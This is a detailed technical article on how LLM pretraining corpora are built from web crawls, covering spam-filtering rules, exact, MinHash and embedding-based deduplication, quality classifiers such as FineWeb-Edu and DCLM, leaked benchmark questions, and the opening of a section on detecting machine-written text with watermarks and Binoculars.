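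## Removing spam and duplicates

After the sites for a corpus are chosen, billions of their pages still need cleaning. Most of the filtering rules still in use date from 2019 to 2021 and were designed for the spam of that time.

### Extracting the text

Corpus builders can use Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which includes page menus, or extract the main text from the raw HTML. Penedo and colleagues compared the two by training small models on each. The models did clearly better on text extracted with trafilatura, an open-source tool. But extraction is one of the most expensive steps in the pipeline, so Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb, considers the ready-made text a reasonable choice for teams with small budgets.

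Some unwanted text remains even after careful extraction. The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) deletes lines such as "3 likes" and navigation button labels, and drops the whole page if those lines make up more than 5% of it.

### Rules against spam

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) sets out the rules used to filter C4. Most of the crawl's plain text was gibberish, menus, error messages or duplicates, and the rules were meant to keep only natural English. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes a second set of rules, which DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher. These target automatically generated pages and text not meant for people to read, such as keywords for search engines. FineWeb combines Gopher's rules, most of C4's, and three new ones.

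| Rules | What they remove | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Lines that don't end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | Menus and other site text |
| C4 | Lines under 3 words; pages under 5 sentences | Fragments |
| C4 | Lines containing "Javascript" | Browser warnings |
| C4 | Pages containing "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket | Placeholder text; code |
| Gopher | Pages under 50 or over 100,000 words, or with an average word length outside 3 to 10 characters | Text of abnormal shape |
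| Gopher | Pages with more than 1 hash sign or ellipsis per 10 words | Strings of symbols |
| Gopher | Pages where over 90% of lines start with a bullet point or over 30% end in an ellipsis | Lists and cut-off previews |
| Gopher | Pages where under 80% of words contain a letter | Numbers and symbols |
| Gopher | Pages with fewer than two of the words *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | Keyword lists and incoherent English |
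| FineWeb | Pages where 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation | Short lists and page layout text |
| FineWeb | Pages where duplicated lines hold 10% or more of the characters | Repetition |
| FineWeb | Pages where 67% or more of lines are under 30 characters | Lists and menus |

Gopher's filtering rules also include 13 limits on repetition within a page. For example, a page fails if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if its most common two-word phrase takes up more than 20% of its characters. C4 also drops any page with a word from a list of obscenities. DeepMind avoided such lists because they remove a disproportionate amount of inoffensive text associated with minority groups.

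### What the rules contribute

Filtering as a whole helps. In the RefinedWeb tests, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7% on six benchmarks when trained on raw text, 54.3% when the text was filtered, and 56.2% when it was also deduplicated. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 57.4%, 58.2%, and 59.8%. In both cases, deduplication added at least as much as the filtering rules. The same rules did not improve every other corpus, and the team had to loosen them for the Pile to avoid deleting books and code.

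Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules separately on a crawl from 2019. The rule on final punctuation gave the largest single gain on the HellaSwag benchmark, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The remaining rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%, so FineWeb uses only those. Most of that 7% came from the curly-bracket rule, which removed 2.8% of tokens, and the limits on length, which removed 4.3%. Each gave a small gain. The rules on placeholder text, JavaScript warnings and cookie policies removed less than 0.5% each, too little to be worth a separate test.

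FineWeb chose its own rules more systematically, by comparing a better and a worse version of a 2013 crawl on more than 50 statistics, such as the share of lines ending in punctuation. It set thresholds where the worse version had more pages, which gave 16 candidate rules, and trained models on the output of each. Together, the three chosen rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The evidence for individual rules is weaker. All 16 candidates scored between 42.0% and 42.9%, and each score averages only two training runs, so chance may explain part of the ranking.

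The limit on duplicated lines is also uncertain. The paper's main text puts it at 10% of characters, as in the table above, but its list of tested rules puts it at 1%. The lower figure seems more likely because the rule removed 12.5% of tokens, and Hugging Face found that duplicated lines held only about 0.5% of characters on average in two older crawls.

Rules tuned to ordinary prose can delete good pages that contain other kinds of content. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that the traditional rules would have kept only 32.6% of the 39.1 billion pages in its pool. Formulas fail the limits on symbols, for instance, and technical outlines can fail the limit on bullet points. The team dropped five rules, loosened three, and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code, after which 87.3% of the pool passed. Their benchmark comparisons with other corpora test whole pipelines,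 so they don't isolate the effect of keeping the extra pages. Other builders still use the old limits. *FLUX* (2026), for example, lists Gopher's thresholds unchanged.

### Fluent text passes the rules

The RefinedWeb paper uses "machine-generated spam" to mean lists of keywords, boilerplate and strings of special characters. Rules can recognise such pages by their form. A page from a current language model has full sentences, normal punctuation and little repetition, so it passes the rules for the same reasons as a carefully written human page. Some of the text that people write to mislead models also passes.

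Before running an AI-text detector, He and Govindan apply Gopher-style rules from Dolma, a public corpus, to find pages with enough prose for the detector. Among English pages with at least 200 tokens, 79% of those from 2014 passed, compared with 85% of those from 2020 to July 2026. The pass rate did not fall as machine-written prose spread, but the web changed in many ways between the two samples, so the rise doesn't show that machine-written pages pass more often than human ones.

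A more refined statistic probably also misses fluent machine-written text. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores each page by how common its words are in the corpus. Well-formed prose mixes very common words such as "the" with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions. The filter therefore discards pages whose average word frequency, or the spread around it, is far from the median, which catches runs of symbols, stray foreign text and lists of nouns. It took 15 minutes on a 6-billion-token corpus, compared with 216 GPU-hours for a filter that runs a language model over every page, and models trained on the text it kept scored higher on average across 20 benchmarks. But fluent machine-written text presumably has much the same mix of words as human prose, so its scores would look normal.

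### Exact copies and repeated passages

Deduplication compares pages with one another, so it can remove text that looks good on its own. The simplest method computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each page's full text and keeps one page per hash. This takes little compute and removes many pages. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of the web pages left after Olmo 3's rules were exact copies of others. Li and colleagues applied the method before any rules, and it cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

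A single changed character gives a page a different fingerprint, and many pages share only a passage, such as a licence or a disclaimer. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, therefore search for repeated passages:

1. They join the whole corpus into one long sequence of tokens.
2. They sort every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. The sorted list is called a suffix array.
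3. Identical passages now sit next to each other in the list, so one pass through it finds every pair of neighbours that start with the same 50 or more tokens.
4. They delete the repeated passage and keep the rest of the page.

Removing repeated passages cut 7.2% of the tokens in C4, even though C4's builders had already deleted repeated three-sentence spans. One 61-word sentence of wedding-design advice had appeared 61,036 times. Removing either duplicate passages or duplicate pages made models about ten times less likely to reproduce memorised text, without making them worse at predicting new text.

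Building a suffix array for an entire modern corpus takes a lot of computing resources, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes, so dataset builders split the corpus into parts and search each one separately. In *GneissWeb*, Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) did this with FineWeb, which had removed only whole duplicate pages, and kept the first copy of each repeated passage. Ettinger and colleagues looked for repeats of at least 500 bytes and removed 14% of Olmo 3's remaining web text.

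### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Finding pages that differ in only a few scattered words requires another method, and most builders use MinHash. It estimates how similar two pages are without comparing them directly.

The software first breaks each page into all its sequences of five consecutive words. The similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of sequences that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. A 500-word page, for example, has 496 sequences. If two such pages differ only in ten scattered words, each differing word changes five sequences, so the pages share 446 out of 546 and *s* is about 82%.

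A hash function then gives every sequence an effectively random number, and the software records only the smallest number on each page. Every sequence from the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two minimums are the same exactly when that sequence appears on both pages, so the chance that they match is *s*.

One agreement is weak evidence, so FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 minimums agree in at least one band. With *b* bands of *r* functions:

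- The chance that all the minimums in one band agree is *s*^*r*.
- The chance that they don't is 1 − *s*^*r*.
- The chance that no band agrees is (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
- The chance that at least one band agrees, which counts as a match, is 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

If two pages are 75% alike, the chance that all eight numbers in a given band match is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The chance that none of the 14 bands match is then 0.90^14, or about 0.23, so the chance of a match in at least one band is about 77%. Bands also save work, because the software can look up pages with the same eight numbers in a band instead of comparing every pair.

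The table compares FineWeb's settings with RefinedWeb's, which use 450 bands of 20. The second column assumes two pages of equal length.

| Similarity | Share of each page's sequences found in the other | Matched by FineWeb's settings | Matched by RefinedWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 92% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| 50% | 67% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 46% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

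RefinedWeb's settings separate similar from dissimilar pages more sharply, but they need 80 times as many hash functions. Penedo and colleagues considered the less precise cut-off a fair price for the savings. (The RefinedWeb paper gives its settings as 20 bands of 450. This looks like a slip, because those settings would match almost nothing but identical pages.)

Some builders check each match before deleting anything. Lee and colleagues require matched pages to also be more than 80% alike, measured by the number of token edits needed to turn one into the other. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar check. Ettinger and colleagues instead calculate the exact similarity of the pages that MinHash groups together.

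### Templates and newly written pages

MinHash works very well on templated spam. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages, identical except for names, products or dates. One set of flight advertisements differed mainly in the cities, the months and the number of flights a week. The largest group of near-duplicates had 250,933 pages.

FineWeb removes more of a large group of similar pages than the table suggests, because it links matches into chains. If pages A and B both match page C, all three form one group, and FineWeb keeps only one. Suppose thousands of pages share a template, and each fills the gaps with text that appears on no other page. If any two pages are 50% alike, the template supplies two thirds of each page's sequences. The chance that all 8 minimums in a band come from the template is then (2/3)^8, or 3.9%, and the chance that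 this happens in at least one of a page's 14 bands is 43%. Pages whose minimums in the same band all come from the template match one another, so FineWeb would delete roughly 43% of the set, even though any two pages have only a 5% chance of matching directly. If the pages are 75% alike, it would delete about 99%.

Pages that a language model writes separately have no shared template for deduplication to find. Lee and colleagues observe that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote the same source. This presumably holds for most model output too, although models do reuse stock phrases. Two pages with a similarity of 30% would have almost half their five-word sequences in common, yet FineWeb would match them only about once in a thousand comparisons. Separately generated articles on one subject probably share far less than that.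 Publishing more of them doesn't make them easier to catch, because no common text links them. None of the deduplication studies described here measures how similar such pages are, so this conclusion rests on the arithmetic and on how language usually works.

Deduplication removes copied machine-written text, such as one generated article posted on a hundred sites. It treats copied human writing the same way.

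### Comparing meaning instead of words

Embedding-based deduplication tries to find pages that convey the same content in different words. A small model turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that pages with similar content get similar lists. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes how one such method, SemDeDup, works on pages taken from FineWeb:

1. It cuts each page into chunks of 512 tokens, computes an embedding for each chunk, and averages them.
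2. It sorts the pages into 1,000 clusters of similar embeddings.
3. Within each cluster, it removes pages that lie closer to another page than a set distance.

After deduplicating with MinHash, Li and colleagues used embeddings to remove another 19.4% of their pages, reducing the total from 7.97 billion to 6.42 billion. Many were templated pages, such as tax calculators for different places, that MinHash had missed because too much of their text varied. Some groups of these pages contained hundreds of thousands of pages. Others were copies of one page from different dates that had changed too much for MinHash to match. Models trained without this step were worse.

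The method should also catch some of the machine-written pages that MinHash misses, especially when many are versions of one article. Removing these pages may become more important as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, pages with the same meaning affect training more like exact copies do.

Pages written independently about the same subject can also have similar embeddings, so they risk being mistaken for duplicates. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of pages at each level of similarity, and many of the matches were wrong. Technical pages are especially likely to be wrongly matched because they share so much terminology. The team therefore stopped deleting pages based on a single match. Each match now adds points, with more for closer matches, and the team deletes a page only if its total exceeds 10.

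| Similarity of embeddings | Points per match | Wrong matches, one match enough | Wrong matches, with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Even with points, at least a fifth of the matches at every level are wrong. Points also favour pages on unusual subjects over pages on popular ones, because a page with many close neighbours gathers points quickly. A careful human-written guide to a common illness could have dozens of neighbours, some human-written and some not, and the method has no preference for keeping the human-written ones. A machine-written page on a subject few others cover would stay. Embeddings therefore catch some of what MinHash misses, but only repeated content, and using them also removes some independent human writing.

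### Deduplicating across snapshots

Common Crawl often collects the same page again over the years, so a corpus builder must also decide whether to deduplicate each snapshot separately or all of them together. Penedo and colleagues first applied MinHash across all 96 of FineWeb's snapshots together, expecting that removing more duplicates would always be better. They started with the newest snapshot and removed any page that matched one they had already kept. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored hardly better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated, and far below models trained on RefinedWeb.

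To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication across all snapshots had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed part on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on each part. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

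Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them matched RefinedWeb's scores. Four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, made the results worse.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, which appear within every snapshot. Groups of fewer than about 100 copies often consist of one page that the crawler collected repeatedly. A page that appears only once across all the snapshots may be of lower quality than one that stays online for years. Reducing every page to a single copy therefore gives the worst pages a larger share of the corpus.

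Hugging Face's tests may understate the harm from repetition. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of 20 trillion, so a page that appears in all 96 snapshots would appear about twice in the sample on average. Training on the full corpus could repeat it 96 times. Hugging Face acknowledges that this makes the effect of deduplication hard to measure.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which is to remove near-duplicates across 99 snapshots and then repeat selected text on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues take the same approach for Olmo 3. They accept that frequently copied pages tend to be better, but prefer to remove the copies and repeat the pages that a quality classifier scores highly. This is compatible with FineWeb's result, since both approaches give better pages more weight.

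The choice between deduplicating each snapshot separately and deduplicating across all of them probably also affects the share of machine-written text in a corpus. A page that someone wrote in 2014 may appear in dozens of snapshots, while a machine-written page from 2025 can appear in only a few. Deduplicating each snapshot separately keeps many copies of the older page, but deduplicating across all of them leaves one copy of each, which raises the newer page's share. No one seems to have measured this effect. If the builder then repeats the pages that a quality classifier scores highest, the final balance between human-written and machine-written text depends largely on those scores.

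## Scoring pages with learned quality classifiers

Filtering rules and deduplication still leave billions of pages, many of them not worth training on. Most builders now score these pages with a quality classifier and keep or repeat the ones that score highest. This step brings some of the largest measured gains in the pipeline. The classifiers may also favour text from language models, because builders train them on such text or on language models' judgements.

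### How a quality classifier works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

1. The builder collects a set of good examples and a random sample of ordinary web pages.
2. Software turns each page into an embedding.
3. A simple statistical model learns to tell the two sets apart.
4. The model gives every page in the crawl a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong with the good examples.
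5. The builder keeps the highest-scoring fraction.

A quality classifier's score for a page depends on how much more common such pages are among the good examples than on the web. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of good examples and web pages, its ideal score is *r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the share of such pages among the good examples divided by their share of the web. Suppose encyclopedia articles make up 30% of the good examples and 20% of the web. Then *r* is 1.5 and the score is 0.6. If worked answers to questions make up 5% of the good examples but only 0.5% of the web, *r* is 10 and the score is 0.91. The classifier ranks the worked answers higher, although articles are six times as common among the good examples.

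Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on text that classifiers had selected using various sets of good examples. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, but often made models worse at predicting the good examples. With two of the sets, strict selection made models worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. The filter seems to help mainly by removing pages that look like ordinary web text, including most of the noise.

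### GPT-3's classifier and perplexity filtering

For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a quality classifier with WebText, Wikipedia and books as its examples of good text. OpenAI then sampled pages at random, favouring high scores but letting some low-scoring pages in, rather than applying a fixed cut-off. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes the same kind of sampling as a way to limit the effect of a classifier's biases. According to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a 2021 experiment found that aggressive filtering could make GPT-like models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the filter's target was a poor stand-in for what the models needed.

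The other early method was perplexity filtering, which measures how well a language model predicts a page. If the model gives a page's *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. CC-100, an older public corpus, was filtered to keep pages with low perplexity under a simple model of Wikipedia's text.

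Seo and colleagues describe a later version that discards the pages farthest from the median in either direction. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, and the CC-100 version favors the most predictable pages, while the later one removes some of them. Both versions do poorly on noise unlike the scoring model's training data and can mistake repetitive text for valid prose.

### FineWeb-Edu: copying a language model's ratings

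Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, by training a small model to reproduce a large model's ratings of web pages. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points for separate criteria. They prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a linear regression on embeddings of 410,000 of these pages to predict the ratings, and used the other 50,000 to check it.

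Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours. The team kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU when trained on this text and 33% when trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, the science test that includes ARC-Easy, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on held-out pages, where F1 combines precision and recall. This treats Llama's ratings as correct, so it measures how well the classifier reproduces them, not whether they are sound. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, note that the classifier's embedding model reads at most 512 tokens. The later parts of a long page therefore presumably don't affect the page's quality score.

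### DCLM: imitating good answers

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared several filters on the same pool of web text, already cleaned by rules and deduplication. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filter's output and averaged its scores on 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
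| Top 20% of pages by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether each page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The best-performing filter was also one of the simplest. It used fastText, an open-source tool that classifies a text from its words and short word sequences, without a large neural network. Favouring well-linked pages, which would reduce machine-written text, made the model perform worse than using no further filter. The team could not measure how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

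The choice of good examples for training the classifier mattered more than the choice of filter. The best set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. In a test with 7-billion-parameter models, filtering with a classifier trained on this set gave a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for sources like GPT-3's and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%, which scored 39.8 and 38.7.

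The resulting corpus, DCLM-baseline, contains 1.4% of the documents in the original pool. Adding Wikipedia, books and other edited sources to an early version lowered its average score from 31.1 to 29.5, although adding the same sources to three corpora that were less heavily filtered raised their scores.

### Nemotron-CC: combining classifiers

FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers select very different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) applied both to one snapshot from 2021. Of the pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% were rated as high quality by both. These shared pages made up less than a quarter of FineWeb-Edu's selections and about a sixth of DCLM's.

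Su and colleagues therefore combined three classifiers. One was DCLM's, and they built the other two like FineWeb-Edu's, each with ratings from a different language model. Each classifier sorts pages into 20 equal-sized groups by score, and a page gets the highest group that any of the three assigns it. For each group, they continued training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture containing text from that group. They then used the benchmark results to sort the groups into five quality levels.

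They also trained 8-billion-parameter models on the pages that each method rated as high quality, using the same 13 snapshots. This is fairer than comparing results from separate projects.

| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Trained on Mixtral's ratings | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
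| Trained on Nemotron's ratings | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Three combined | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

The combination's main advantage is that it yields more than twice as much high-quality text as DCLM's classifier, with about the same benchmark scores. It has a small lead on the nine tasks, but DCLM would come first without one test of social reasoning, on which the DCLM model scored 12 points lower.

Taking the highest classifier score lets in pages that only one classifier overrates. The team also exempted high-scoring pages from the usual rules, after finding that the rules removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Exempting only these pages raised MMLU by two points compared with dropping the rules for all pages, but it makes the score the main safeguard for the most important text.

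Both basic designs remain in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers to other languages and finds only modest differences between the resulting models.

### Olmo 3: thresholds by topic, and repetition

Using a single quality score threshold for the whole web changes the mix of topics. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for instance, strongly favours pages about education and history over those about business, entertainment or travel. The Olmo 3 team avoided this by ranking pages only against others on the same topic. It divided each of its 24 topics into 20 groups by score, for a total of 480.

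Within each topic, a curve sets how often each quality group repeats. One example curve drops the bottom 40% of a topic's text and includes the top 5% seven times. When the team needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% and adding single copies of other good pages worked better than taking the best quarter once.

Repeating the highest-scoring pages gives them a large share of the training text. Suppose a topic has 100 pages of equal length, and the builder drops the bottom 40, uses the next 55 once and uses the top 5 seven times. Those five pages then supply 35 of the 90 page-copies, or 39%. If, hypothetically, 20% of the middle pages and 40% of the top ones were machine-written, such pages would make up 28% of the training text. Ranking within topics wouldn't prevent this, because the classifier can score machine-written pages higher within every topic.

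### Whether classifiers favour machine-written text

DCLM's training data gives a reason to expect such a preference. Its classifier learns to separate OpenHermes answers and Reddit posts from a sample of web text, nearly all of it written before ChatGPT's release. GPT-4's stylistic habits are common in the first set and almost absent from the second, so pages that share them should have a high *r* in the formula above. The classifier may therefore work partly as an AI-text detector, except that the builder keeps the pages it flags. The size of this effect is uncertain, since people wrote the Reddit posts, and words that signal a topic or a question-and-answer format may matter more than style.

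Other classifier builders use even more machine-written material. Olmo 3 adds two collections of chatbot conversations to DCLM's good examples. Gohari and colleagues use DCLM's classifier alongside a second one, whose good examples include synthetic text and pages that a language model rated as educational. The good examples for *MiniCPM4* (2025) include textbook-style content from language models.

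With FineWeb-Edu, any preference for machine-written text would come from the language model that rated the pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students rating each page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's on the 0-to-5 scale. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. The model's higher average ratings also don't show that it prefers machine-written text.

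The concern applies to perplexity filters because models mostly choose probable tokens, which makes their output easy for other models to predict. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that the probabilities a scoring model assigns also vary more smoothly along machine-written text than along human text. This held even when the scoring model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the human text dated from 2023, too late to be in GPT-2's training data.

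Few experiments measure the preference directly. The closest is another by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, who had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored each page before and after the rewrite with three classifiers of the FineWeb-Edu type.

| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
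| Trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

After rewriting, average scores on FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of pages moved from below the threshold of 3 to above it. If about 9% of the original pages passed, as FineWeb-Edu's share of tokens suggests, and few dropped below the threshold, rewriting would have raised the pass rate to roughly 15%.

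This shows that presentation alone can change a classifier's decision. It doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because a person who rewrote the same pages in the same style might have raised their scores just as much. It also doesn't test DCLM's classifier, where there is the most obvious reason to expect a preference for machine-written text. That classifier did favor Poison Fountain's text, but the text's technical subject could explain much of the preference.

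What a builder needs to know is how often a classifier keeps machine-written pages compared with human pages on the same subject and of similar length. If it keeps a share *a* of machine-written pages and a share *b* of human ones, and their prevalence beforehand is *p*, then:

prevalence after filtering = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If 23.6% of pages are machine-written, as estimated for August 2026, a classifier that kept 20% of them and 10% of human-written pages would raise that share to 38%. A classifier that kept both at the same rate would leave the share unchanged.

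Tests of whether a quality classifier prefers a model's style need to control for page length. Visokay and colleagues find that machine-written text is more common on long pages, even after adjusting for language, domain ending and how well-linked the sites are. A classifier that rewards detailed explanations would probably favour longer pages, and so increase the machine-written share even if it had no preference for a model's style.

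### Quality or style

Some builders would not object to this, because they think a clear and accurate page is useful training data no matter who or what wrote it, and a garbled one isn't, even if a human wrote it. The benchmark gains support filtering for quality, and readers often like model-edited text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people who compared scientific passages with versions polished by a language model tended to find the polished ones clearer and more exciting, although they preferred the original in a substantial number of cases.

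The benchmark evidence for quality classifiers is weaker than it looks because most of it comes from older text. DCLM's entire pool predates 2023. Its results show that human-written pages resembling good chatbot answers make useful training text, but not that pages written by chatbots are equally useful, or that they remain so when they make up a quarter of the web.

The opposing view is that these scores reward fluent, well-organised text regardless of whether it is true or why someone published it. The rewriting experiment supports this view, since rewriting raised the scores even though it was meant to keep the information the same. Readers of the scientific passages also tended to agree about clarity but disagreed about which versions were more trustworthy.

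Nait Saada and colleagues argue that if one set of text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should do better even at predicting the dirty one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This prediction held when they mixed clean text with deliberately corrupted text, but not for text that quality classifiers had ranked. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject. Classifiers still improve models by removing noise, but this finding is a reason not to treat a high score as evidence that a page is reliable.

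The two views conflict more on new pages than on old ones. Before chatbots, writing a well-organised explanation took effort, so good style was some evidence that the author had taken care over the content. A language model can now produce that style easily. A classifier's scores are therefore probably a weaker guide to the content of a page from 2026 than to that of one from 2016, and a builder who relies on tests with old snapshots may not notice the change.

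### Leaked test questions

Classifiers can also select for things that nobody intended, such as benchmark questions. While building a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025, *GAPERON*) hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages and ranked the whole collection with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed all 25 questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make those questions about 20 times as common in the corpus, and keeping the top 10%, DCLM's own threshold, would make them 10 times as common.

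FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently, probably because both classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles test questions. DCLM's good examples contain many short questions with direct answers, and FineWeb-Edu's ratings are higher for teaching material. The team trained its own classifier on a language model's ratings of general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, and that classifier did not noticeably raise the questions' ranking.

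The effect may be visible in real corpora. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training text, which was filtered with DCLM's classifier, but for only 1% in its predecessor's. Some matches are harmless phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?", and the two corpora differ in other ways, so the classifier may not explain the whole increase.

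Leaked questions don't seem to explain DCLM's high scores. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could find from the corpus and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Their search could have missed reworded questions, but a large effect should still have shown up.

Avoiding this kind of selection may lower benchmark scores. Models trained on text from Godey and colleagues' classifier scored below most comparable models on benchmarks, although a language model acting as judge rated their continuations better. The team names several other possible causes for the lower scores, including its training software. Still, a builder who chose classifiers by benchmark score alone would probably have rejected this one, and the scores would not have shown what text the winning classifier was letting in.

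## Detecting text written by language models

Quality classifiers score how a page reads, regardless of who wrote it, so reducing the machine-written text in a corpus requires a tool that estimates whether a language model wrote each page. The three main kinds of tool look for a watermark, measure how predictable the text is to another language model, or apply a classifier trained on labelled examples.

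### Watermark checks

In a common design, the operator's software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the possible next tokens into two halves, and makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. The split changes at every position. Someone with the key can repeat the splits and count how many of a passage's *n* tokens fall in the favoured half. For text without the watermark, that should be about half. The test converts any excess into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above what chance would give:

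*z* = (hits − *n*/2) / (√*n* / 2)

A passage of 400 tokens with 240 hits has a *z*-score of 4. In theory, only 0.003% of unwatermarked passages score higher than that.

*ByteMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark on bytes instead of tokens, compares theoretical false-positive rates with results on human text in English, Chinese and German. When the test counted every occurrence of a repeated phrase as new evidence, a threshold of 2 flagged 5.1% of the Chinese passages and 4.0% of the German ones, instead of the expected 2.28%. Counting each distinct combination of context and byte only once avoids these extra false positives.

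With a threshold of 4, a well-behaved test would wrongly flag about 1.2 million of the 38.7 billion pages left after Olmo 3's rules, a negligible share. But watermark checks only cover text from operators who add a watermark and then share the key or run the test for the builder, who must arrange this with each operator. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) adds that editing the text, which is easy to do, can greatly weaken a watermark.

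### How Binoculars works

The other two kinds of detector need no help from the operator, and zero-shot detectors don't need examples of machine-written text either. They rely on language models' tendency to choose likely tokens, which gives the models' output low perplexity. However, perplexity alone is a poor test because it also depends on the subject. A machine-written page about a rare beetle may be harder to predict than a human-written recipe for pancakes.

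Binoculars, an open-source detector, corrects for this with two closely related models, here called A and B:

1. Model A reads the text and gives a probability to every possible token at each position. Its "surprise" at a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Its average surprise at the tokens in the text is the log-perplexity.
2. Model B also gives a probability to every possible token at each position. The log-cross-perplexity is A's average surprise at all these possible tokens, weighted by B's probabilities.
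3. The score is the first number divided by the second.

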